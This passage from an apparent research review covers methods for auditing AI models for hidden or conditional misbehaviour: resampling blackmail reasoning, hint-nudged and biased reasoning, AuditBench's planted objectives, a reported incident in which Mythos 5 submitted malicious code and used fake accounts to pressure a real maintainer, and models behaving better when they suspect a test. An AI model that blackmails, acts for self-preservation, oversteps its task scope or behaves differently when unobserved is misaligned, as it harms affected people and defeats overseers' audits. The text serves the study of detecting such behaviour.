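Macar and colleagues took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing for good after one to four rounds of resampling, and they mattered less than sentences that set out a plan. Even under the stricter version, their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate if there were just two outcomes, each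 about equally likely.

The result for plans is less convincing than the one for self-preservation. A model that decides against blackmail is unlikely to write a blackmail plan, so choosing continuations without a plan will tend to select those without blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any effect. A similar bias could have made the self-preservation sentences look important too, but they hardly seemed to matter.

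The researchers also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other reasoning texts mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences resampled from the model at that point had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail completely. A tester who used only handwritten edits would have underestimated how much the reasoning matters.

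Macar and colleagues describe the self-preservation result as a null finding, not as proof that the models lack such a motive. The decision could depend on the threat to the model's survival even if no sentence about that threat had any effect. To find out whether the threat matters, a tester would edit the emails so that the company keeps Alex.

Their experiment with hints shows how this can happen. A model answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers found 40 questions on which the hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase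 was usually gradual.

In "nudged reasoning", a hint influences many of the model's small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider, and no single sentence has to be false. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. When another model, Qwen3-8B, assessed job applicants, the sentences it chose to write accounted on average for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions between Black women and White men with identical CVs. Someone checking the reasoning would see ordinary comments about whether the applicant was overqualified.

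Even in honest reasoning, it is hard to see which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step in a solution to a mathematics problem changed the chance that the model would reach its final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first such step had no effect on this chance, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models picked out the important steps from the text better than a simple baseline did, but performed well below the level the measurements would have allowed.

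### Looking for planted objectives

To compare auditing tools, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. AuditBench provides 56 such models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each of the 14 behaviours and two to discourage the models from confessing to them. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another plants flaws when it writes the reward functions used to train other AI systems.

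The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
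| Starting the model's answers for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the most successful method, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the model being tested continues them as text outside the usual chat format. Without the helper, the first three tools in the table did no better than ordinary chat. Success rates also varied widely between models. Text completion with the helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

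Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. They did help with some behaviours, such as hostility to AI regulation. On one model with that behaviour, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools each succeeded in 14 or 15.

A tool could also reveal useful evidence without helping the agent find the answer. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and with plain text completion it never tried the tool in two-thirds of runs. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent, as when steering towards honesty made models confess to things they hadn't done. And sometimes the agent misread the evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. The two behaviours can look alike in a single answer, so a better test would vary the length of the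 conversation while keeping the user's opinions the same.

AuditBench compares auditing tools, not definitions of dependence. None of its agents received Shapley values or ablation scores for the same inputs, so its results don't show which definition works best. The same sampling methods worked much better when a helper model wrote the prompts, which shows that varied inputs can matter a great deal. To compare definitions, researchers could give agents the same model and inputs, with scores calculated under different definitions, and check which agents correctly predict the effect of new edits.

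### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 showed serious misbehaviour that nobody had planted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The model had internet access and no cybersecurity safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs.

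In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing the summary of earlier work that a model uses on long tasks. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added statements that suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

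After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

By the but-for test, the attack didn't depend on the evidence that the maintainer was real, although an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. One explanation is that the model would have attacked whether or not it believed he was real. Another is that the belief mattered, but the model found ways to dismiss the new evidence while working on the task. The additions changed the summary but may not have changed what the model concluded from it.

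Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was himself an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that this is a form of motivated reasoning. However, reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model. Resampling the sentences that call the maintainer simulated, as Macar and colleagues did with self-preservation, would help to show whether those sentences cause the attack or are only an excuse for it.

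Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Still, an auditor who relied on asking the models would have judged several of them much too favourably.

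### When the model may know that it is being tested

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. Models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack, but Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets by its belief that they were simulated. An auditor who makes a test look more realistic could therefore see either more misbehaviour or less.

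A simple rule shows why this kind of dependence is hard to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves if it has an opportunity (O) and the situation doesn't look like a test (T):

misbehave = O AND NOT T

If every input in the audit looks like a test, T is always 1 and the model never misbehaves. Every score computed from the model's outputs on these inputs is then zero, as it would be for a trigger that never appears in the test data. The auditor can reveal the rule only by changing T to 0 while the opportunity is present.

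With a real model, removing the signs of a test is much harder than deleting a phrase. Many small details may make a situation look like a test, and changing them all may change other things that affect the decision. The model may also recognise the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues give such unspoken awareness as an example of a possible cause that has no clean counterfactual.

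One solution is to build tests that models can't distinguish from real use, so that their behaviour can't depend on the difference. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. Using this method, AISI found no research sabotage by three Anthropic models. But a model that guessed right slightly more often than chance could still behave slightly better in tests. AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

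In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use an approach that doesn't require a realistic test. They trained five models to misbehave only when told in their instructions that nobody would review the answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard methods of getting models to reveal such behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from harmless versions.

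The researchers then trained both versions on open examples of the bad behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly. They measure this with the ratio

R = score after changing a share p of the trainable weights / score after changing all of them

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour. When they changed 5% of the weights, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the harmless versions did. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from.

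It also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had run a large automated search that found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run a piece of code, but none that made it rage at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires the auditor to guess roughly what the hidden behaviour is, though not when it occurs. A high ratio suggests that the model has the behaviour, but the auditor would still have to edit inputs to find out what triggers it.
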